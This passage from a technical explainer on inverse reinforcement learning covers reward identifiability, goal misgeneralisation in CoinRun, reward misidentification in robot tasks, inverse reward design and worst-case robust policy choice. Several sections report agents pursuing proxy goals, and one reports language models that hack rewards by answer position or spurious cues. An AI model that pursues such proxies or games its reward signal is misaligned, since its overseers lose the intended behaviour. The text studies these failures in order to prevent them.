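|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paved path | 9 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Grass verge | 9 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Coin toss between them | 9 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

A maximum-entropy fit that starts with equal weights applies the same correction to both features, so it ends with g₁ = g₂ = 0.25 and rates the two routes equally at 8. This tie results from the fit's starting point and is not evidence that the routes are equally good. If the operator's actual weights are −9.5 for grass and 10 for parks, the sum is still 0.5, but the verge earns −31 and the paved path earns 47.

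The coin toss earns 8 under every split because its grass and park totals are equal, as they were for every policy at home. A feature-matching learner would choose it because it is the mixture closest to the operator's totals of (8, 2, 2).

The same ambiguity arises with robot arms. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a person teaching a robot to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The demonstrations fit both "reach for the cup" and "go to the place beside the bowl". In their tests, some existing methods led the robot to focus on the bowl, so it failed when the bowl was gone. *CIVIL* lets the teacher attach markers to the objects that matter and describe the task in words. Robots trained this way succeeded more often than those that had to work out the relevant objects themselves, especially on unseen versions of the tasks, and the teachers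 needed less time in total.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known experiment on features that separate after training, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the correct reward instead of demonstrations and still got the wrong behaviour (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained a neural network on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then placed the coin at random in the test levels.

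The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to optimise a different reward. They compare it to IRL, where the same behaviour can be optimal under two rewards that differ in other situations. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward in every training level, so the reward signal can't distinguish between them.

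To find out which goal the agent had learned, they examined its policy, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so a policy that matched it would have stopped there. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached it. Position, wall and coin had always coincided in training, but in this test the critic gave its highest values near the wall while the policy kept moving right.

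Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels of *CoinRun*. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moves and jumps to the right at random, so most of the coins it got were simply on its way. Their own method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, compares images from the new levels with the old rewarded ones and produces two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. After a person looked at one image for each candidate and picked the coin, the agent got it in 71.70% of levels, still missing it in over a quarter.

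Training on levels that separate the goals also helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels separates the true goal from a proxy. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it may stop at this one whenever α is no larger than ε. In one experiment, a simulated mouse searched a maze for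 cheese that was usually in the corner. Ordinary training failed until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and training succeeded once about 1% of levels had the cheese away from the dish.

The researchers also tested training methods that choose levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods were generally more robust because such levels tend to be ones where the goals call for different behavior. However, they need a correct reward signal in those rare levels. The delivery operator's recordings provide an equivalent signal only if some come from streets where grass and parks occur separately.

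### Which feature the learner picks

When training does not settle the split between features, the learning algorithm and the order of training determine it. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It mostly chose by colour, going to the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way.

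Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a given colour and shape, in one or two stages, then had every agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, which included colours and shapes it had never seen. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The choices were also fairly consistent. Using the same exponential choice model as IRL, a single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This shows that an agent can have orderly preferences among new objects even though its training never rewarded any of those choices.

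The order of training also affected the agents' preferences. Agents still valued features of the first goal after a second stage that did not involve them. If the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agent valued the shared feature more and the new one less, so reversing the two stages could significantly change its final preferences. A learner's choice between the paved path and the grass verge could similarly depend on which deliveries it saw first.

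Language models show the same pattern. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained on factual questions, which come with a particular text cue and need a web search, and on maths questions, which need a Python interpreter. When a maths question comes with the cue at test time, the agent searches the web. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to pick answers by position.

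### Learned rewards that predict well and fail

In CoinRun the reward was correct but the policy went wrong. A reward learned from data can also go wrong, by confusing features that occur together. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) fitted rewards to 52,326 comparisons between pairs of recorded runs for each of three simulated robot tasks. The comparisons were generated from a known true reward, so the learned rewards could be checked against it. The table shows how often the learned reward scored the better run higher in unseen pairs, and how often policies trained on each reward succeeded.

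| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most recorded runs of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from in front, so its distance to the mouth and its signed difference in position along one axis shrank together. The learned reward favoured a low signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, while the distance grows. The optimised robot therefore moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. The learned reward scored this policy at 277 and the truly good one at 124, so the optimiser was working correctly.

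Irrelevant inputs made this worse. In the reaching task, the true reward doesn't depend on joint angles and speeds, but the learned reward could use them, and the arm learned to fold and spin. Performance fell almost linearly with the number of these features Tien and colleagues left in. A longer feature list makes it less likely that a relevant feature is missing, but each added feature can correlate with the true one in the demonstrations and stop doing so in new situations. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the same risk in rewards for language models, where the length or style of an answer can affect the learned reward without affecting the true one.

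### Treating a written reward as evidence

Even an engineer who writes the reward by hand has only some situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that optimizes it as written drives straight through.

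They propose that the robot should treat the written weights w̃ as evidence about the true weights w. The engineer chose w̃ because it led to good behaviour in the environment she was thinking of. Let μ̃ be the feature expectations of a robot that optimises w̃ there. The assumption is that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·μ̃)

where β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w:

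P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·μ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of w, before the robot sees the written reward, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·μ) over the behaviour of every reward the engineer could have written. Each term of that sum requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by using a random sample of rewards or by replacing Z(w) with the corresponding sum over trajectories used in maximum-entropy IRL. With this second method, the robot acts as if it had seen β demonstrations with the totals μ̃.

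Suppose an engineer writes the weights (1, −0.5, 0) for the delivery robot with the four original routes in mind. Optimising them gives route B, so μ̃ = (8, 2, 0). No route crosses ice, so i appears in neither w·μ̃ nor Z(w). If the prior treats i as independent of the other weights, the robot therefore remains as uncertain about i as before. The engineer's zero for ice carries no information, because any other number would have produced the same behaviour on these routes.

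Uncertainty about the weights doesn't by itself make the robot careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average reward over all possible weights is the same as using the average weights, and the average of i is zero if its positive and negative values are equally likely. Their planner instead samples weights from the distribution and chooses the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the samples.

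Suppose g is 0.5 and the sampled values of i range from −3 to 3. Compared with B, E gains between −13 and 17, and H gains between −0.5 and 2.5. Either could be worse than B, so the planner stays on B. If the range were −1 to 1, H would gain at least 0.5 and the planner would choose H. Because the home environment provides no evidence about ice, the engineer's prior determines how cautious the robot is about it.

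The comparison with B is essential because, without it, an arbitrary choice of zero on a sensor's scale can change the plan. Suppose a sensor records ice as the number of metres above 5, so that E scores 0 and B scores −5. Without a reference point, B's reward is 7 − 5i, which falls to −8 at i = 3, while E's is 9 for every i, so the cautious planner would drive onto the ice. Subtracting the totals of a reference route removes this effect. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the training totals μ̃ as the reference, which makes the robot fall back on feature matching when it is uncertain. They attribute this to their test maps being similar to their training maps, so that a trajectory like the old ones was usually still available.

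Inverse Reward Design tested its method on grid maps and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. The method reliably avoided the lava when the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In a second version, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but in the test lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for the lava, while the method's cautious planner preferred targets on which both sensors agreed.

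The most demanding version had no lava feature. Each cell instead produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the engineer's reward came from a regression on 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. Many weightings of the 50 numbers fit those three terrains equally well but give lava different rewards, so the planner still avoided it. This partly solves the problem of the unlisted ice, because raw measurements can differ on a new terrain even if nobody has defined a feature for it. When the reward used the output of a terrain classifier instead, every method did much worse. The classifier had to label each lava cell as one of the three known terrains, and it labeled some of them as targets.

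Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the planner avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The method also fails if no weighting of the robot's features comes close to the true reward, for example if the only feature is the terrain's colour in red, green and blue values. They expect the robot to do better if it uses its uncertainty to decide what to ask the engineer. To choose between B and H, the robot would only need to ask whether crossing half a metre of ice is worth a minute.

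## What makes a recovered reward safe to use in a new environment?

Asking the engineer can settle a weight that the recordings do not determine. So can further demonstrations from an environment where that weight affects the expert's choices. If neither is available, the learner has to find a policy that does tolerably well under every reward consistent with the recordings.

### Watching the same expert in two environments

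Suppose only routes A and B were open in the old district, and the operator took each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The log of the ratio of B's frequency to A's is then 2w₁ + 2w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on minutes and grass. With true weights of 1 and −0.3, this sum is 1.4, so the operator takes B on 80% of deliveries. Adding any multiple of the harmless direction (1, −1) to the weights leaves the sum unchanged.

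The operator then works for a few weeks in another district, Northside, which offers one route with totals (7, 0, 0) and one with (9, 4, 0). The log ratio there is 2w₁ + 4w₂, which (1, −1) does change. Northside has its own harmless direction, (2, −1), but moving along it changes the sum in the old district. Together the two districts give

2w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.4

2w₁ + 4w₂ = 0.8

and the only solution is (1, −0.3). The ice weight stays open because neither district has any ice.

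In general, demonstrations leave a direction in the reward weights undetermined only if moving the weights along it would not change the expert's behavior in any environment where the learner has watched the expert. This assumes that the expert's reward and degree of randomness are the same in every environment.

If every state-action pair has its own weight, counting the surviving directions is a matter of linear algebra. The harmless directions under the dynamics P are then the potential-based shaping changes, v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), with one free number v(s) per state. Write this formula as a matrix E − γP, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state, and put the matrices of two environments side by side:

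[E − γP₀, E − γP₁]

The combined matrix has 2|S| columns, and each independent direction that the two environments share lowers its rank by one. They always share at least one, since a constant v adds the same amount to every reward, so the highest possible rank is 2|S| − 1. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two experts who maximise reward plus an entropy bonus reveal the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix reaches this rank. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give a similar condition in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and conclude that two environments are typically enough.

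The leftover constant is harmless unless runs can end early, in which case a constant bonus favours policies that prolong them.

The second environment can even have the same transition probabilities as the first if the expert there discounts the future differently. Rolland and colleagues note that this works under the same condition that lets a single expert reveal a reward that doesn't depend on the action. The condition fails if some non-constant function of the next state has the same average after every action. In the extreme case where actions don't affect the next state at all, changing the discount factor adds no information about the reward.

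### Fewer unknowns, or more questions

Restricting the class of possible rewards also rules out harmless changes to the reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and if that policy is worse than what the person would have done, the person is surprised and shows the agent the optimal one. The agent tries to minimize the number of surprises. According to Cao and colleagues, this work shows that a reward that depends only on the state can be recovered up to its scale and a constant if the environments are suitably chosen. The scale remains unknown because the person always acts optimally, so their behavior has no randomness to measure it against.

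Suppose a designer can offer the operator any pair of routes. If the operator always takes B at home, g is between 0.25 and 1. If one new route saves 5 more minutes than the other but crosses 8 more metres of grass, an optimal operator takes it only if g is at most 0.625, so either choice halves the interval. After five choices that each halve the interval, it is about 0.02 wide.

But restricting the reward to states doesn't always make it safe to use in a new environment. In the two-state example from the section on changed dynamics, the true reward and its reversal both depend only on the state, and the demonstrations couldn't distinguish them because the expert's actions had no effect.

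Recruiting more demonstrators in the same environment has a similar limitation. Kim and colleagues prove that each additional demonstrator leaves the set of compatible rewards the same size or smaller. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator is close enough to optimal and spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody had visited. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered ten pairs and the new one spends 30% of the time on others, it is enough to declare that the new one is less than 0.03 from optimal, on a scale where all rewards add up to 1. Adding demonstrators can narrow the interval for g, but it can't remove a harmless direction, because that direction changes no comparison in that environment for any demonstrator.

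### Rewards that almost fit both experts

The two equations for the old district and Northside had exact numbers on the right. Real frequencies contain chance errors, and how much these matter depends on how different the districts are. If we replace Northside with Southside, where the faster route saves 2 more minutes and crosses 2.2 more metres of grass, the true log ratio is 2 − 0.66 = 1.34. Measuring it from about 600 deliveries gives a typical error of 0.1. If the learner measures 1.24, the equations give weights of 1.5 and −0.8, so the estimate of g is 0.53. With B and D closed, the robot then prefers A to C and loses 1.2 per delivery, because the true g is 0.3. With the same error in Northside, the estimate of g would be 0.33, and the robot would correctly take C.

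Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a recovered reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, a learner that optimises it comes within ε of the best possible value of the true objective. This objective is the reward plus an entropy bonus. They show that the rank condition does not guarantee ε-transferability for any useful ε when the learner has only finitely many recordings.

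Their counterexample adds a second expert to the two-state example, in which the first expert's actions have no effect. In the second expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, plus a small β if the expert takes action 0 in state 0. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, so a learner who knew both policies exactly could recover the reward. But the reversed reward fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. With β = 0.01, the second expert takes action 0 in state 0 with probability of about 49.8% under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed reward. It would take roughly 50,000 observations of this choice to tell the two rewards apart with reasonable confidence.

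If the learner settles on the reversed reward and moves to the new environment from the earlier comparison, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put its regret at about 4.81. Without the entropy bonus, the regret is 4.5.

### How different the environments must be

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how far apart two spaces of directions are. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions at right angles to those already used. For the spaces of harmless directions in two environments, the first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constant. The second is zero exactly when the spaces share another direction, so the rank condition is equivalent to the second angle being above zero. In the counterexample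 with β = 0.01, the second angle is about 0.4°.

The angle between two districts' harmless directions affects how precisely their recordings determine the robot's weights. In the plane of the weights on minutes and grass, imprecise recordings from one district confine the weights to a strip along that district's harmless direction. A second district gives another strip, and the true weights lie where the two overlap. If the strips are equally wide and cross at a small angle θ, the overlap is long and thin, and its far corner is 1/sin(θ/2) times as far from the centre as the edge of a strip. The old district's strip crosses Northside's at 18°, so this factor is about 6. It crosses Southside's at less than 3°, and the factor is 42.

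Their theorem for two experts has the same form. If neither expert loses more than ε̂ under the recovered reward, that reward is ε-transferable to any dynamics whatsoever, with

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

where θ₂ is the second principal angle and η and σ are constants that describe how strongly optimal behaviour responds to changes in the reward. The sine is squared because, with an entropy bonus, the loss grows with the square of the error in the reward. At 0.4° the angle alone multiplies ε̂ by about 100,000.

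The constants in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bounds can be very large. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factor exp(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward, τ is the weight of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. With R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 485 million. They acknowledge that their bounds describe the worst case and may be far from tight. Using Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness, avoids the exponential factor.

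Another theorem covers a reward learned from one expert and used under new dynamics P:

ε = (2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) }

Here D is the largest distance between two permitted rewards, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. More recordings reduce only the ε̂ term. The other term remains unless the learner sees the expert in another environment or rules out more rewards in advance.

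The largest angle is small whenever the transition probabilities are close, so rewards transfer well to slightly changed environments. But large changes in the dynamics don't guarantee a large angle. Suppose the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in another, whatever action is taken. Because actions have no effect in either environment, the harmless directions are the same, and observing an expert in the second adds no information about the reward.

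To test the theory, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a 6 × 6 grid in which wind sometimes pushes the agent one step further. Two experts had the same randomly drawn reward, but one acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind of equal strength. The probability of a push ranged from 0.01 to 1, and the learner received between 1,000 and a million recordings per expert. The learner then acted in a full-strength south wind and in a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than before. Stronger winds gave a larger second angle and better results in both test grids, and more recordings brought the learned reward closer to the true one. When the angle was small, the learned reward depended heavily on the search's random starting values.

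These guarantees require experts whose choices are partly random, in a way the learner can model. If the experts don't fit that model, the bounds grow by an amount that more recordings can't remove. An operator who always takes the best route provides no log ratios, so their choice in Northside would show only whether g is above or below 0.5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult for experts who always choose the best option, unless the class of rewards is smaller or there are extra assumptions about which rewards fit.

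### Choosing where to demonstrate

A demonstration takes a skilled person's time, while changing the environment may take little effort. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics lab that can easily vary the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles. They ask which environments a learner should choose for the expert from a fixed list, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

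Their measure of what an environment can reveal is an information matrix, which records how much the expert's behaviour would change if the weights changed in each direction. For an operator who chooses between two routes whose totals differ by d, the information about a direction v from one delivery is proportional to

p(1 − p)(v·d)²

where p is the probability of taking the first route. A harmless direction has v·d = 0, so the deliveries carry no information about it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the operator finds the choice difficult, and nearly zero when one route is clearly better. Demonstrations of easy choices therefore reveal little, even about directions that matter elsewhere.

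The learner adds up the information it has collected so far and computes the information gain of each environment. An environment's gain is the largest ratio, over all directions, between the information one more demonstration there would add and the information the learner already has. The learner then asks the expert for a demonstration in the environment with the largest gain.

Suppose ten districts are available. Nine offer the same choice between A and B as the old district, and the tenth is Northside. With two kinds of choice like these, the information gain from a district is one divided by the number of deliveries already seen of its kind. After 90 deliveries of the A-or-B kind and 10 in Northside, the gain is 1/90 in each of the nine districts and 1/10 in Northside, so the learner chooses Northside. Over 100 deliveries, cycling through the districts would give Northside 10, while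 Villin and colleagues' rule would give it about 50. With true weights of 1 and −0.3, the rule lowers the typical error in the grass weight from about 0.37 to 0.23.

The gain depends on the expert's choice probabilities, which depend on the unknown weights, so the method starts with a warm-up phase that cycles through all environments until its estimate is good enough to compute the gains. After that, the bound on the largest loss in any listed environment shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The bound also grows with the number of weight directions that the listed environments can together reveal. The bound for simple cycling grows with the number of environments instead, so the active rule has the better guarantee when there are more environments than directions. For the ten districts, the factor is 2 instead of 10.

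For environments that are not on the list, part of the loss comes from directions that no listed environment reveals. Only a longer or more varied list can reduce that part. For example, if the list consists of ten ice-free districts, no selection rule will reveal anything about ice.

In the experiment that compared copied policies with recovered rewards, Villin and colleagues also varied how the learner spread its 100 trajectories over the ten training environments. The table again shows the largest loss over the unseen environments.

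| Where the expert demonstrates | Equal differences | Varied differences |
|---|---|---|
| One environment only | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Cycling through all ten | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| An earlier environment-design method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Warm-up, then largest information gain | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Largest information gain from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

When all environments differ from each other about equally, nearly all of the improvement comes from using several of them, and the order hardly matters. When some are near-duplicates and others are unusual, the active rule has about a third less loss than cycling through the environments. In that case, it mostly chooses environments that are either similar to many others or very unlike the rest.

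The largest saving came from a set of 100 random mazes, where choosing by information gain from the start needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. But the proof covers only the version with a warm-up, which caught up after about 60 trajectories. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary. The rule often picked unsolvable mazes, which turned out to be useful. If walls block every goal but the rest of the maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another.

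All of these environments were small enough to solve exactly, and Villin and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

### Choosing for the worst compatible reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that when no more recordings will be available, most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the existing ones and optimise it as if it were the true one, without estimating how wrong the result might be. Lazzati and Metelli propose taking every compatible reward into account when choosing.

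Their framework describes a problem by its feedback and its application. Feedback is anything that rules out rewards, such as demonstrations or a person's comparison of two runs, and the feasible set contains the rewards that remain. The application consists of the options to choose from and a loss L(r, x), which is the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. The learner picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss:

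min over x of max over feasible r of L(r, x)

Lazzati and Metelli define the uninformativeness of feedback for an application as the smallest loss that any choice can guarantee from that feedback.

Suppose the operator always takes B, so g is between 0.25 and 1, and then B and D close. The robot must choose between A and C, and its loss is the regret. C beats A by 3 − 6g. If the robot takes C with probability p, its regret is largest at one end of the interval. At g = 0.25 the regret is 1.5(1 − p), because the robot sometimes takes A when C is better. At g = 1 it is 3p, because the robot sometimes takes C when A is better. Both equal 1 at p = 1/3. The table compares this mixture with the policies that other methods choose.

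| Policy | How a learner arrives at it | Regret at g = 0.25 | Regret at g = 1 | Average regret over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | Optimises a fitted g of 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Always A | Optimises the midpoint, g = 0.625 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% A, 40% C | Comes closest to the old totals | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| 2/3 A, 1/3 C | Minimises the worst regret | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The same recordings are sufficient for other uses, since the worst-case loss is zero both in the old district and after the new bridge opens. In this framework, the undetermined weights are a problem only when the rewards compatible with the recordings imply different actions.

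Lazzati and Metelli point out that many imitation algorithms, including Abbeel and Ng's, already follow the worst-case principle. When the goal is to imitate the expert in the same environment, matching the expert's feature totals reduces the worst-case loss to zero.

In one experiment, a simulated person, Alice, assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a road. Without knowing these values, the learner has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, from demonstrations and comparisons, narrow the possible difference to between −0.62 and 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish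 which policy Alice prefers.

Lazzati and Metelli have an efficient algorithm for some applications of this type of question, but they note that no single simple algorithm can handle them all.

### Averages and their assumptions

A learner can use an average reward instead of guarding against the worst one. Kim and colleagues describe other work in which Lazzati and Metelli select the centroid of the compatible rewards and derive a closed formula for it. In the robot's case, the centroid of the interval is g = 0.625, and optimising it gives "always A". This policy has the lowest average regret in the table, at 0.25, but it loses 1.5 if g is really 0.25.

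The centroid depends on how the designer describes the rewards. The interval from 0.25 to 1 minute per metre can also be written as 1 to 4 metres per minute. If every value on the second scale is equally likely, the average of g is 0.46 instead of 0.625, and the robot should always take C. Bayesian methods make the choice of scale explicit by starting with a probability distribution over rewards and updating it with the demonstrations. A learner that then maximises the average reward does well if the distribution is reasonable. Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst case because they assume no such distribution.

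Their approach gives the same result whether the designer measures the trade-off in minutes per metre or metres per minute, since the set of rewards is the same, but the result depends on how the designer compares losses under different rewards. In the table, a saved minute is worth 1 for every g. If the designer instead scales each reward so that the absolute values of the weights on minutes and grass add up to 1, the worst regrets are 1.2 for A and 1.5 for C, and the best mixture takes C on 44% of deliveries.

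A policy that minimises the worst regret can still be dangerous. Suppose the robot must choose between B and the icy route E, and the ice weight can be anything from −10 to 10. E's advantage over B, 2 + 5i, then ranges from −48 to 52. Staying on B could miss a gain of 52, so the choice with the smallest worst regret is to take E on 52% of deliveries. The planner from inverse reward design, which compares each route's worst case with B, would stay on B. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but regret counts a missed gain as a loss, so an engineer who worries about accidents should not use it as the objective. Even the best mixture has a worst regret of about 25 per delivery, a clear sign that the recordings don't support this use. In such cases, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback or accepting weaker guarantees.

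The worst-case loss is calculated only over the rewards in the feasible set. If the operator takes B out of habit and the true g is 3, the mixture of A and C loses 5 per delivery, five times the calculated maximum. A designer who doubts that the operator is optimal can allow for some suboptimality, as Kim and colleagues do. This enlarges the set and usually raises the worst-case loss.

Computing the worst-case loss also helps decide which demonstration to request next. If only A and C are open, one choice by an optimal operator in Northside is enough, because the routes there differ by 2 minutes and 4 metres of grass, the same ratio as A and C. Whichever route the operator takes, the robot learns which of A and C is better, and the worst regret falls from 1 to 0. A district where the faster route saves 3 minutes but crosses 10 more metres of grass is less useful, because if the operator takes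 the slower route, g could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, and the worst regret falls only to 0.86.
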